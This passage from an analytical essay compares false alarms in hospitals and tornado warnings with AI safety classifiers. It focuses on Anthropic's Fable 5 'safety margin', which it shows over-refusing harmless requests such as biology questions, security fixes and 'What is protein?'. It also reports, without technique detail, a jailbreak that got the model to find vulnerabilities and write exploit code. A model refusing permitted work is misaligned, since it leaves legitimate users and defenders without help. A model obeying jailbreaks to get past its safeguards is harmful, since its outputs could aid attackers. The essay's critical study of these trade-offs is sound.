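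Nurses also ignore many alarms they consider useful. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) recorded nearly 6,000 critical alarms in a Dutch unit for premature babies. When no nurse was in the room, one came within 90 seconds only 26% of the time. But half of the low-oxygen alarms, the most common kind, lasted ten seconds or less, so many ended before a nurse could have arrived. Nurses were more likely to come if an alarm lasted longer or the baby was unstable, and most said that critical alarms were clinically relevant.

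This may explain why alarm fatigue looks worse in surveys than in filmed behaviour. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites a finding that 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. A nurse could truthfully say this and still respond to nearly every alarm that mattered.

### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms. People who get a warning have their own lives at stake, and they can look at the sky, turn on the television or ask a neighbour. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no cry-wolf effect.

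Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) challenged that consensus with records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. The researchers used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to test whether tornadoes did more harm in places where a larger share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. A longer warning time had a benefit of about the same size. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

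This result is hard to dismiss because it concerns deaths and injuries, which warning systems are supposed to prevent. But the casualty records do not show who heard a warning or took shelter. A difference between regions that the regression did not account for could also have produced the pattern.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people, usually within a month of a tornado or tornado warning in their area, and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken any protective action. In the researchers' model, a ratio ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of acting by about 18% and the odds of sheltering, as opposed to doing nothing, by about 39%.

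Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning. In 2016 they ran four online surveys with 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur, and matched participants' postcodes to five years of warning records. The average participant lived in a county where almost 90% of warnings had been false, and about 30% lived in counties where every warning had been false.

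The two surveys conflict, since Lim and colleagues had enough data to detect an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues reported. In Lim and colleagues' two models, a ten-point rise in the ratio was associated with increases of 3% and 6% in the odds of acting. The margins of error include no change and a small fall, but not the 18% fall that Trainor and colleagues found.

Trainor and colleagues' estimate may be less reliable than its statistics suggest. Their 804 respondents came from only 17 events, each in a different county, so the study compared only 17 false-alarm ratios. A few violent tornadoes in counties with low ratios could have produced much of the effect. Each county's ratio also included the year of the event, so a warning followed by a real tornado would have lowered the ratio while giving people an obvious reason to shelter. Trainor and colleagues urged significant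 caution about the result.

The survey by Lim and colleagues has different weaknesses. It relied on people's memories of warnings that may have been years old. A typical county had about 13 warnings in five years, so one or two tornadoes could change its false alarm ratio a lot. "Taking action" also included collecting supplies, which is much easier than spending an hour in a cellar.

People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had taken action, as were people who thought the alerts were more accurate. This pattern is hard to explain on any view, though perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions. Lim and colleagues concluded that forecasters who are undecided about a warning should issue it. This conclusion is stronger than a survey with a null result can support, particularly as Simmons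 and Sutter's casualty figures suggest that extra false alarms would cancel out the benefit.

### Why the field studies disagree

Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of a false alarm. The Weather Service counts a warning as false even if a tornado forms but touches down outside the warned area or at a different time. Someone who watched it pass a mile away would probably think the warning had been right. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and some of them talked about being lied to. About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

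A near miss could maintain or even increase people's trust in warnings if they see it as proof of danger. Lim and colleagues found that people felt much more relief and gratitude, and no more anger, when a tornado failed to arrive than they had felt under the warning. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44% also said they would be more critical of them. These answers concerned a hypothetical warning, and in the survey by Trainor and colleagues, people's definitions of a false alarm did not predict whether they acted. The near-miss explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly.

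Hospital alarms also produce near misses, in which the alarm is accurate but no action is needed. In the 2015 study, 76% of alarms in the intensive care unit described the patient's condition correctly, but only 13% required action. On the ward, the figures were 39% and 1%. An intensive care nurse who responded to an alarm and found slightly low oxygen would have learned that the monitor was working, while a ward nurse would more often have found that the monitor was wrong. Nurses responded faster in intensive care, but they also had fewer patients there.

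How authorities present a warning may affect whether people see a false alarm as a near miss or a mistake. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026), a paper on volcano warnings, argues that compliance falls most when people treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and that authorities could instead present alerts as signs of increased risk. It cites the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean, which people later judged justified although no major eruption followed. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open with the public, but cautions that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective at prompting action over time.

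People may also tolerate false alarms because they do not know how common such alarms are. Participants in the survey by Lim and colleagues estimated the share of false alarms at 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and their estimates did not correlate with the records for their counties. In the earlier telephone survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as one or two on a scale of ten. Nobody tells the public afterwards that a warning was false, and people who sheltered during the storm may never find out.

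This makes Trainor and colleagues' main result odd. The actual false alarm ratio in a county predicted what people did, but their beliefs about the ratio did not. Either false alarms change people's habits without their noticing, or something else about those counties explains the difference.

Workload may explain part of the difference between hospitals and the other settings. A family that hears a tornado warning has one alarm to deal with and can usually drop everything else, but a nurse with four patients can't. Extra work also brought back the cry-wolf effect in the chemical-plant experiments. A nurse may therefore be slow to respond because of other work, even while trusting the alarm.

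Habits that form over years are the hardest explanation to test. A study that counts alarms over two hours cannot detect a general unresponsiveness to alarms that a nurse developed in the first year of the job. In the 2017 hospital study, nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 minutes for the rest. A slow-growing cry-wolf effect could explain the difference, but experienced nurses may also be better at recognising alarms that can wait. A German survey, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, found no significant difference in reported alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. But the survey had only 70 participants, and even eight days a month in intensive care exposes nurses to many alarms.

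The tornado studies measure exposure over years, but they disagree with each other, so long-term habits cannot be the whole explanation. To test the role of these habits, researchers would need to follow new nurses or new residents for several years and record how quickly they responded to true alarms, which none of the studies here did.

### Whether AI users have the same protections

The people who coped best with false alarms could usually judge the danger for themselves. Controllers could see the traffic, and nurses knew their patients. They also had reason to care, because a missed alarm could have killed someone in front of them or, in a tornado, their own family. Some alarms were obviously more serious than others, and at least a few turned out to be true.

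A nurse's knowledge of a patient sometimes makes an alarm more believable, whereas harmless users' knowledge of their own intentions can only make a refusal less believable. Unlike residents, who underestimate how often tornado warnings are false, these users are also unlikely to underestimate how often the safeguard is wrong about them.

The relief that Lim and colleagues found after false tornado warnings has no obvious equivalent for AI safeguards. A family can be glad that their house is still standing, but a harmless user whose request an AI system blocks has avoided no danger and is more likely to be annoyed.

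The near-miss explanation might still apply to people who do dual-use work. A toxicologist whose question about a nerve agent triggers a block can see why a company would be careful, and may find the block reasonable though unnecessary. No one would find it reasonable to block "What is protein?" If the tornado research is a guide, a safeguard that blocks a hundred borderline requests may lose less goodwill than one that blocks ten plainly harmless ones. A company that reported only its overall false-refusal rate would miss this difference.

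It may also help if refusals differ according to how dangerous the request seems. The Swedish emergency staff could tell a severe alarm from a minor one by its sound, and they kept responding quickly to the severe ones. If an AI company uses the same notice for a request that is almost certainly dangerous and one that merely contains a suspicious word, users have no such cue. However, more informative notices could also help someone with bad intentions work out what the safeguard detects.

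Programmers who answer permission prompts have more of the protections, because they can check each command and often have their own files at stake. But they may be short of time and see few true alarms. A programmer trying to finish a task while an agent asks for approval every few minutes is in much the same position as a nurse with four patients, except that the nurse's monitor marks some alarms as more urgent than others.

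## The view that false refusals are a price worth paying

A company can accept that false refusals annoy people and will drive some users away, and still decide to block more requests. A wrongly blocked question usually wastes a few minutes, while a harmful request that gets through could help someone build a weapon or shut down a hospital's computers. If that harm is thousands of times worse than a false refusal, it makes sense to block many requests that are very probably harmless.

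### When a block is worth its cost

Let c be the cost of blocking a harmless request and m the cost of missing a harmful one, counting everyone's losses and not only the company's. Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, since the block does damage only if the request was harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × m. Blocking is the cheaper choice when:

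p × m > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as:

p > c / (c + m)

This is the earlier rule for answering alarms, but the company applies it on behalf of its users and anyone a harmful request might hurt.

If m is 10,000 times c, the threshold is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. A request with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful is above that, so the company should block it, even though 4,999 out of 5,000 such blocks will be false alarms. On this view, a safeguard can produce many false refusals and still be well designed.

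Critics can accept the formula and dispute the values used in it. Suppose each false refusal also does 9c of harm through lost trust, for instance because some users move to a less guarded model. A false refusal then does 10c of harm in total, and the threshold rises to 10 in 10,010, or about 0.1%. The one-in-5,000 request falls below that threshold, so the company should let it through.

The next table applies both sets of costs to the earlier hypothetical filter, which receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. The table keeps the bell-curve assumption and sets m at 10,000c.

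| Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost without lost trust | Total cost with lost trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | about 370 | about 100,000c | about 104,000c |
| 97 | about 2,800 | about 33,000c | about 58,000c |
| 99 | 9,999 | about 20,000c | about 110,000c |
| 99.9 (on average) | about 59,000 | about 60,000c | about 590,000c |

Counting the cost of lost trust changes the cheapest of the four settings from the one that catches 99 harmful requests to the one that catches 97. The company would then let two more harmful requests through and avoid refusing about 7,200 harmless ones.

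So the disagreement is partly about a number that nobody has measured well. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports some evidence that it is above zero. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening. But this is one person's account, and his business presumably gains when customers use several models. We also can't tell from his account whether the number is nearer to 9c or a tenth of c.

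Estimates of m are even less certain. If a false refusal wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, a ratio of 10,000 puts the cost of a missed harmful request at $10,000. Someone else might think that each miss has a one in a million chance of contributing to a trillion-dollar catastrophe, which would make m $1 million. The threshold would then be about 0.0001%, or 0.001% after adding lost trust. Both are below the example's 0.01% base rate, so this person would block every request that did not look much safer than average. Lost trust raises the threshold about tenfold in either case, but people can easily disagree about m by more than a factor of ten.

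### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made this trade-off publicly in 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run critical software. On 9 June it released a successor in two forms. The same group got Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and everyone got Fable 5, which is the same underlying model behind a set of safety classifiers.

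In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities). It had tuned the classifiers cautiously and expected them to flag some harmless requests. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests instead. Understanding AI wrote that the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

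Most of this strictness came from the classifiers. Anthropic found that Fable 5 itself very rarely refused harmless requests in tests on topics such as user wellbeing and political bias. The company could therefore choose how many harmless requests to block by moving the classifiers' threshold, without retraining the model.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

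In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Intended to block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins to test security), writing exploits | Intended to block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
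| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Intended to allow it, with some false positives |

The safety margin consists mostly of requests in the third category and some in the fourth. Narrowing it would change nothing for a professional penetration tester, whose requests are in the second category.

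Anthropic's reasons for the margin include reducing misses and providing a buffer against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one kind of behaviour. If a classifier blocks only the most dangerous requests, any successful jailbreak gives access to something dangerous. With a wide margin, a minor jailbreak may unlock only harmless requests, which gives the company time to notice and respond.

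The third reason, which may be the strongest, is that a wide margin let Anthropic release the model sooner. If Anthropic had waited for better classifiers, everyone would have kept using Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model in the meantime. Because it launched with crude ones, users got Fable 5's answers to requests that passed the classifiers and Opus 4.8's answers to the rest, much as they would have during a delay. Compared with a delay, then, c is close to zero for many users.

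This argument leaves out the extra risk of releasing a powerful model with imperfect safeguards, which a delay would have avoided. It is also weaker for software developers who reached Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface, because they got an outright refusal unless they had turned on the fallback. The argument weakens further over time. Once the company has a classifier that recognizes more harmless requests, the early launch no longer justifies blocking them.

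Telling users when a safeguard acts may also mean accepting more false refusals, at least at first. When Anthropic abandoned its plan to secretly weaken answers for people building rival models, it explained the trade-off in a Twitter statement that Willison reproduces. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and cause very few false positives. Anthropic nevertheless said that choosing the hidden version had been the wrong trade-off.

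The margin's effect is harder to judge. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Both results are for all the safeguards together, not the margin alone. Anthropic's posts about the margin include no estimate of how many harmful requests it catches that a narrower one would miss, so outsiders can't tell whether it is the right size.

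A later test doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, reports that the classifiers reached the maximum score on the company's own set of harmful cybersecurity requests. A perfect score cannot show how much narrower the margin could be before the classifiers began to miss harmful requests.

### Suspension and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

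Anthropic says its tests showed the bypass was minor, because less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had reached only the safety margin. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although it says government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong.

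The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

That decision is strange under the formula above. If the technique gave attackers almost nothing new, m was small for those requests, and the company should have allowed more of them instead of blocking more programmers. The decision makes more sense if m includes the harm from losing the product. The bypass had made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, to harmless users as well as to Anthropic. The company says it worked closely with the government, but doesn't say the government required the new classifier. Even so, after such an episode, any AI company has a reason to block requests it believes are safe.

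A wide margin may even have contributed to the problem. If Fable 5 had openly allowed routine vulnerability-finding, there would have been less to bypass. Because Anthropic treated a mostly harmless activity as off limits, a harmless result could count as a breach. This is only a guess, since the exploit code might have alarmed officials anyway.

Anthropic has since made the classifiers less strict but kept the margin. It narrowed its biology filter in August, and Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which people usually examine when they don't have the source code, and attackers often don't have it. Anthropic said Fable 5.1 would produce fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards would still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. It kept a wider margin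 because the new model was better at hacking.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 announced a "temporarily wider safety margin" for that model too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likewise describes the two as one model with different safeguards.

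The formula predicts this pattern. As models become more capable, a missed harmful request can do more damage, so m rises and the threshold falls until the classifiers improve. Each margin may be temporary, but people who always use the newest model could keep encountering new ones.

### Who bears the cost

An average of 5% could mean that every user has one session in 20 interrupted, or that one user in 20 has every session interrupted. The day after the launch, the security firm CovertSwarm argued in *Claude Fable 5* that the truth was closer to the second. It said that for anyone in security, "that 5% is the job," whereas an ordinary office worker would hardly notice it.

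SecurityBrief quotes a practitioner whose team found that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more often than it had expected from Anthropic's 5% figure. Common terms in defensive work, such as "CVE", the label for an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, often triggered them. The practitioner called the 5% a false-positive rate, but it is the share of sessions in which a classifier acted, rightly or wrongly. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests blocked would normally be lower.

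Independent testing supports the complaint that refusals are concentrated in certain fields. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. An average refusal rate that included people writing emails would have been of little use to a biologist using Fable 5 in June.

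The hidden safeguard against rival developers is an extreme case. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent as many requests as the average customer, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests. If they sent many more, the share would be lower.

Defenders of the margin can reply that blocks ought to be concentrated because harmful requests are. A question about breaking into a server is more likely to come from an attacker than one about a holiday in Portugal is. Under the rule, the company blocks where p is highest, which is bound to affect some professions more than others.

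That reply works only if each false refusal does about the same harm. Someone who gets one a month may forget about it, while someone who gets one in every session can't use the product for work. Each refusal probably reduces the second person's trust much more, so a single figure such as 9c could be as misleading as the 5% average.

False refusals may most affect the people whose work prevents harm. When a classifier blocks a security engineer, a flaw can go unfixed. Suppose that one in every 1,000 blocked defensive requests leads to damage as great as a missed harmful request. With m at 10,000c, this adds 10c to the average harm from a false refusal and raises the threshold from about 0.01% to about 0.11%, slightly more than the lost trust did in the earlier example. Nobody knows the true frequency, but even one this low would matter.

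Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* makes a similar point about the safeguard against rival developers. It accepts that the safeguard affected a small share of users, but argues that they included people outside the biggest laboratories who help others understand the technology, and that AI's long-term safety depends on such people.

Anthropic agrees that defenders need many of the abilities it blocks. It says that high-risk requests are part of security professionals' everyday work, and that legitimate requests differ from harmful ones in who is asking and with what authorisation. A classifier can't reliably determine either from text. Anthropic has responded by giving the less restricted model to organisations it has checked. This helps a large company in the programme more than a volunteer who maintains a small piece of open-source software, even though the volunteer's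 code may be just as widely used.

The September change on source code suggests that the defenders' objection had some merit. Anthropic allowed the activity because it favours people who own the code and want to fix it, even though Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than the model it replaced. The company evidently thought it could give defenders more access without increasing attackers' access by the same amount.

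### Requests that weaker models can answer

A safeguard prevents harm only if the attacker cannot easily get the same help elsewhere. m should therefore count only the extra harm that follows because this particular model answered the request. If a free tool would have worked equally well, m is close to zero and almost any burden on harmless users is too great.

This objection can be raised against Anthropic's third category, which includes finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. The company says it blocks a large fraction of requests in that category. The July classifier is an even clearer example. It stops Fable 5 from doing what the Amazon researchers had made it do and passes the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities, so the user gets much the same help unless that model also refuses.

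A classifier usually has to judge a request before anyone knows what the model will find. The same request to check a program for flaws could turn up a mistake that any scanner would catch, or one that only a few experts in the world could have spotted. Anthropic says it wants to block the second kind, because Fable 5 would give an attacker something new in those cases. Sending the request to a weaker model is a reasonable way to do this, since the user still gets help with ordinary flaws while the most advanced ability stays out of reach.

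The other reply is that the buffer is useful in itself because it delays attackers. Blocking an easy task prevents little harm directly, but an attacker who has to spend days getting past the classifier for that task has still not reached the hard ones. This is plausible for attacks that need many steps. It is less convincing for a single question such as "What is protein?", since it is hard to see what an attacker would gain by starting there.

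Both replies justify some margin, but they don't show how wide it should be. They are also much stronger when the fallback works well. A user who gets a slightly worse answer from Opus 4.8 loses little, while one who is refused outright gets no answer and may go straight to the free tool.

### Distorted test scores

False refusals also affect people who never encounter one. Companies choose models partly by independent test scores, and researchers use the same tests to track AI progress. When a classifier blocks a test question, the evaluator has to decide whether to count the answer a weaker model gives instead, mark the question wrong or leave it out.

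How a benchmark counts refusals can greatly change a model's score. With fallback answers included, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second on Vals AI's run of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model came 94th. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions after the classifiers blocked them. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

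*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that other evaluators had similar trouble. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its index in place of Fable 5, mostly science questions, and published a blended score of 64.9 that put Fable 5 first. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, recorded refusals on about 35% of them. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%, but its combined score of 22.0% was two points behind. Claude Code recorded the switch between models in a separate log, not in the answer, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with another model's work.

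Leaving out the blocked tasks can also skew the results, because the remaining tasks may be easier or may suit the model better. Another evaluator, the ARC Prize Foundation, declined to run its verified tests for a different reason. Anthropic had begun keeping all prompts to Fable 5 for 30 days to help detect misuse, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

Anthropic has since published scores for both versions on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and the company attributed the gap to tasks where its cybersecurity safeguards intervened. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that the 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics processors, and none is about cybersecurity. If so, the model lost about 8% of its score to false alarms. However, each score has a standard error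 of about two points, so chance could explain some of the gap. Anthropic also ran the test with an older and less precise set of safeguards.

The usual defence of a blended score, which measures the model and its classifiers together, is that it shows what customers receive. That is true for customers whose work resembles the test. A programmer who never triggers the classifiers will get better results than the score suggests, and a chemist will get worse ones. The score also goes out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier, even if the model stays the same. Publishing scores with and without the classifiers, along with the share of tasks blocked in each field, would correct most of this inaccuracy without letting more harmful requests through.

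## The view that users object to who decides, not to the error rate

On this view, people resent a refusal because someone has used power over them, and they would resent some correct refusals too. An AI company could halve its false refusals and still face users who question its right to refuse them. A security engineer may accept that a classifier is rarely wrong and still think that its maker has no right to decide which flaws the engineer can investigate.

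To the engineer, the company lacks legitimacy, which is people's belief that a rule or authority is entitled to be obeyed even when they dislike the result. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good performance does not create legitimacy. Social media gave people a far larger audience than before, but many still came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules for public speech. Abiri expects AI companies to face the same problem, however safe and accurate their systems become.

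### Why people accept decisions they dislike

Much of the evidence on legitimacy comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's research on police and courts. For *Why People Obey the Law*, he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), summarising this and later work in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, report that people who thought the police and courts legitimate were more willing to obey the law. People based that judgement mostly on whether officials used their authority fairly, not on whether they got what they wanted. In one study, people who called the police for help said the problem went unsolved about 30% of the time, but they judged the police mainly by how officers had handled the call.

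Psychologists call this procedural justice and usually divide it into four elements. Voice is the chance to give your side before the decision. Neutrality means the authority applies known rules consistently and explains them. Respect is courteous treatment. The last, trustworthy motives, is the belief that the authority cares about the people it deals with.

People might value fair procedures only because those procedures make fewer mistakes. If so, users who object to who decides would ultimately be objecting to the error rate. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* tested that possibility for American courts and found that it explained only part of the effect of fair procedure on the courts' legitimacy, most of which was direct. Whether judges seemed trustworthy and concerned about the public mattered more than how fairly they seemed to reach decisions.

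Tyler's theory describes what people accept, which may differ from what they ought to accept. On the podcast Common Law, Tyler stressed that it is "not a normative model". A company could therefore win acceptance for a bad rule by enforcing it politely.

### The urge to regain a lost freedom

A second theory gives less reason to expect politeness to help. The psychologist Jack Brehm used the word reactance for the urge to regain a freedom that someone has taken away or threatened. He thought even a well-justified restriction would arouse this urge.

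Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015), in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, tested this with 57 students in Salzburg, who imagined phoning a landlord about a flat. In one version, the landlord refused to rent to a student and hung up. In another, he apologised and explained that earlier student tenants had caused him trouble. A third group imagined getting the flat. On a five-point scale, reactance averaged 3.84 without the explanation, 3.78 with it, and 2.19 in the third group. The explanation also did little to reduce the wish to hit back, for example by posting a bad review.

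Heart rates did differ, rising at once in the students whom the landlord had cut off and later in those who had heard his reason, perhaps because the latter considered it before thinking of objections. With about 19 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the explanation, but probably not a large one.

The landlord's reason was about other students, and the caller could do nothing about it. Similarly, a filter blocks a virologist's request because of what someone else might do with the answer. Such a reason can be sound and still feel unfair to the person who gets it. A reason based on the caller's own conduct might have worked better, but the experiment did not include one.

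### Evidence from content moderation

Social media companies also enforce their own rules on millions of people. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey, conducted with Twitter, of 10,487 users whom the company had recently made delete a tweet for hateful conduct, abuse or promoting self-harm. The survey asked whether the process was fair overall, whether it had particular features such as a chance to respond, and whether the user agreed with the decision.

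The features of the process predicted perceived overall fairness more strongly than agreement with the decision did. An increase of one standard deviation in the process score was associated with an increase of 0.52 standard deviations in perceived fairness, compared with 0.35 for agreement. Of the seven features, respect was most closely linked to fairness, followed by understanding the reason for the removal.

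About 22% of participants broke a rule again within 90 days, and those who had felt fairly treated were only slightly less likely to do so (a coefficient of −0.05). All the factors in the model together explained 3% of the variation in reoffending. Only 5.6% of the users who saw the invitation started the survey. Users annoyed with Twitter may also have given it low ratings on every question, which would make process and fairness look more closely connected than they are.

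Explanations seem to help if they tell people something new. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had just removed. About 60% thought the removal unfair. In written answers, 37% said they did not understand the reason, and 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation thought the removal fairer, particularly if it was informative. It made no difference whether they believed a person or a bot had written the explanation.

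Reddit users who had read a community's rules before posting thought the removal of their posts was less fair than users who had not. Some said their posts were removed even though they had followed the rules. *Common sense or censorship*, an experiment with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal, found that sending users to the community guidelines reduced trust and made the outcome seem less fair. It also found that people considered removal by an algorithm more transparent than removal by a human moderator. So if users object to who decides, they may be objecting more to the company and its rules than to the algorithm.

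Neither survey established which removals were mistakes, so users who disagreed with a decision may have been right. The 0.35 for agreement shows that the decision itself mattered to users. The moderation research therefore supports the claim that procedure matters as well as errors, but not the stronger claim in this view's name, that errors don't matter.

### How an AI refusal measures up

An AI refusal gives users little voice in the decision. A model that declined on its own judgement may change its answer if the user explains the request. But a separate classifier cannot confirm the explanation, and no person hears the user's case before the block takes effect. A user who reports a mistake to OpenAI still faces the same checks in the meantime.

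The safeguards seem less neutral because users cannot see exactly where the boundary between allowed and blocked questions lies. Anthropic publishes categories of what it blocks, but someone who had "What is protein?" blocked one day and answered a few days later would find it hard to believe that a consistent rule applied.

Explaining each block usefully is hard. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations that 20 language models wrote after a rule system denied someone's request, such as an application for benefits. When several rules each ruled out a request, an explanation could give a true reason and still be useless, because the person would fix that problem and be denied again for another. In six of the seven rule systems, a single correct reason almost never helped in such cases. An AI user could have the same experience after removing a suspicious word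 if a file elsewhere in the conversation also triggered the filter.

Refusals can also imply an accusation. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the reasons for refusing. About 70% of refusals described the request as harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong, while only 6% cited the company's rules. The oldest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the comparison, from early 2024, apologised in more than 90% of refusals. By early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%.

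Moral disapproval may be reasonable when a request is harmful, but a user who gets the same wording for a harmless request has good reason to feel insulted. Li and colleagues did not test harmless prompts, ask users how they felt, or include blocks by separate filters. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that give people feedback, found that people felt direct messages threatened their freedom more than polite ones did. Politer wording might therefore help a little, although the landlord's apology in Salzburg apparently did not help.

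./techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (19 November 2026) shows how quickly a block can make a user suspect a company's motives, though it is only one angry developer's anecdote. Claude Code had found a security flaw in the developer's own product that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. Applying for an exemption would have meant waiting several working days, giving up any exemption from data retention and handing over an identity document, with no guarantee of success. "Approval to appropriately protect your own service!" the developer complains, adding that criminals ask nobody for approval. The developer finished the job with openly downloadable models such as GLM 5.3, and wondered whether Anthropic wanted regulators to protect it from competitors before it sold shares to the public.

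The developer took the identity check as a second insult, though someone who had stolen the code could have made the same request. The complaint began with what looks like an ordinary error. Anthropic classes fixing known flaws as benign, and if the safeguard had allowed the fix, the developer would not have needed an exemption that day.

### Rules that may not deserve enforcement

Some philosophers think a refusal can be wrong even when the model has understood the request. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) consider people who want help getting around a rule, such as a tenant facing a housing policy that discriminates against families. Because the request does involve breaking a rule, a test that counts refusals of safe requests would not count this refusal as an error. They argue that not all rules deserve compliance. A rule may come from a body with no authority to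 make it, be unjust or absurd, be sound but unfairly applied, or allow for justified exceptions. In their view, a model makes a moral mistake if it refuses without considering any of this, because it treats a discriminatory landlord's rule like a fair one.

To see how often this happens, the three philosophers used an AI model to write 1,290 requests, including a control group in which the rule was fair. They kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the injustice at once. They gave the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families and had a separate model grade the answers. Human reviewers closely agreed with the grades.

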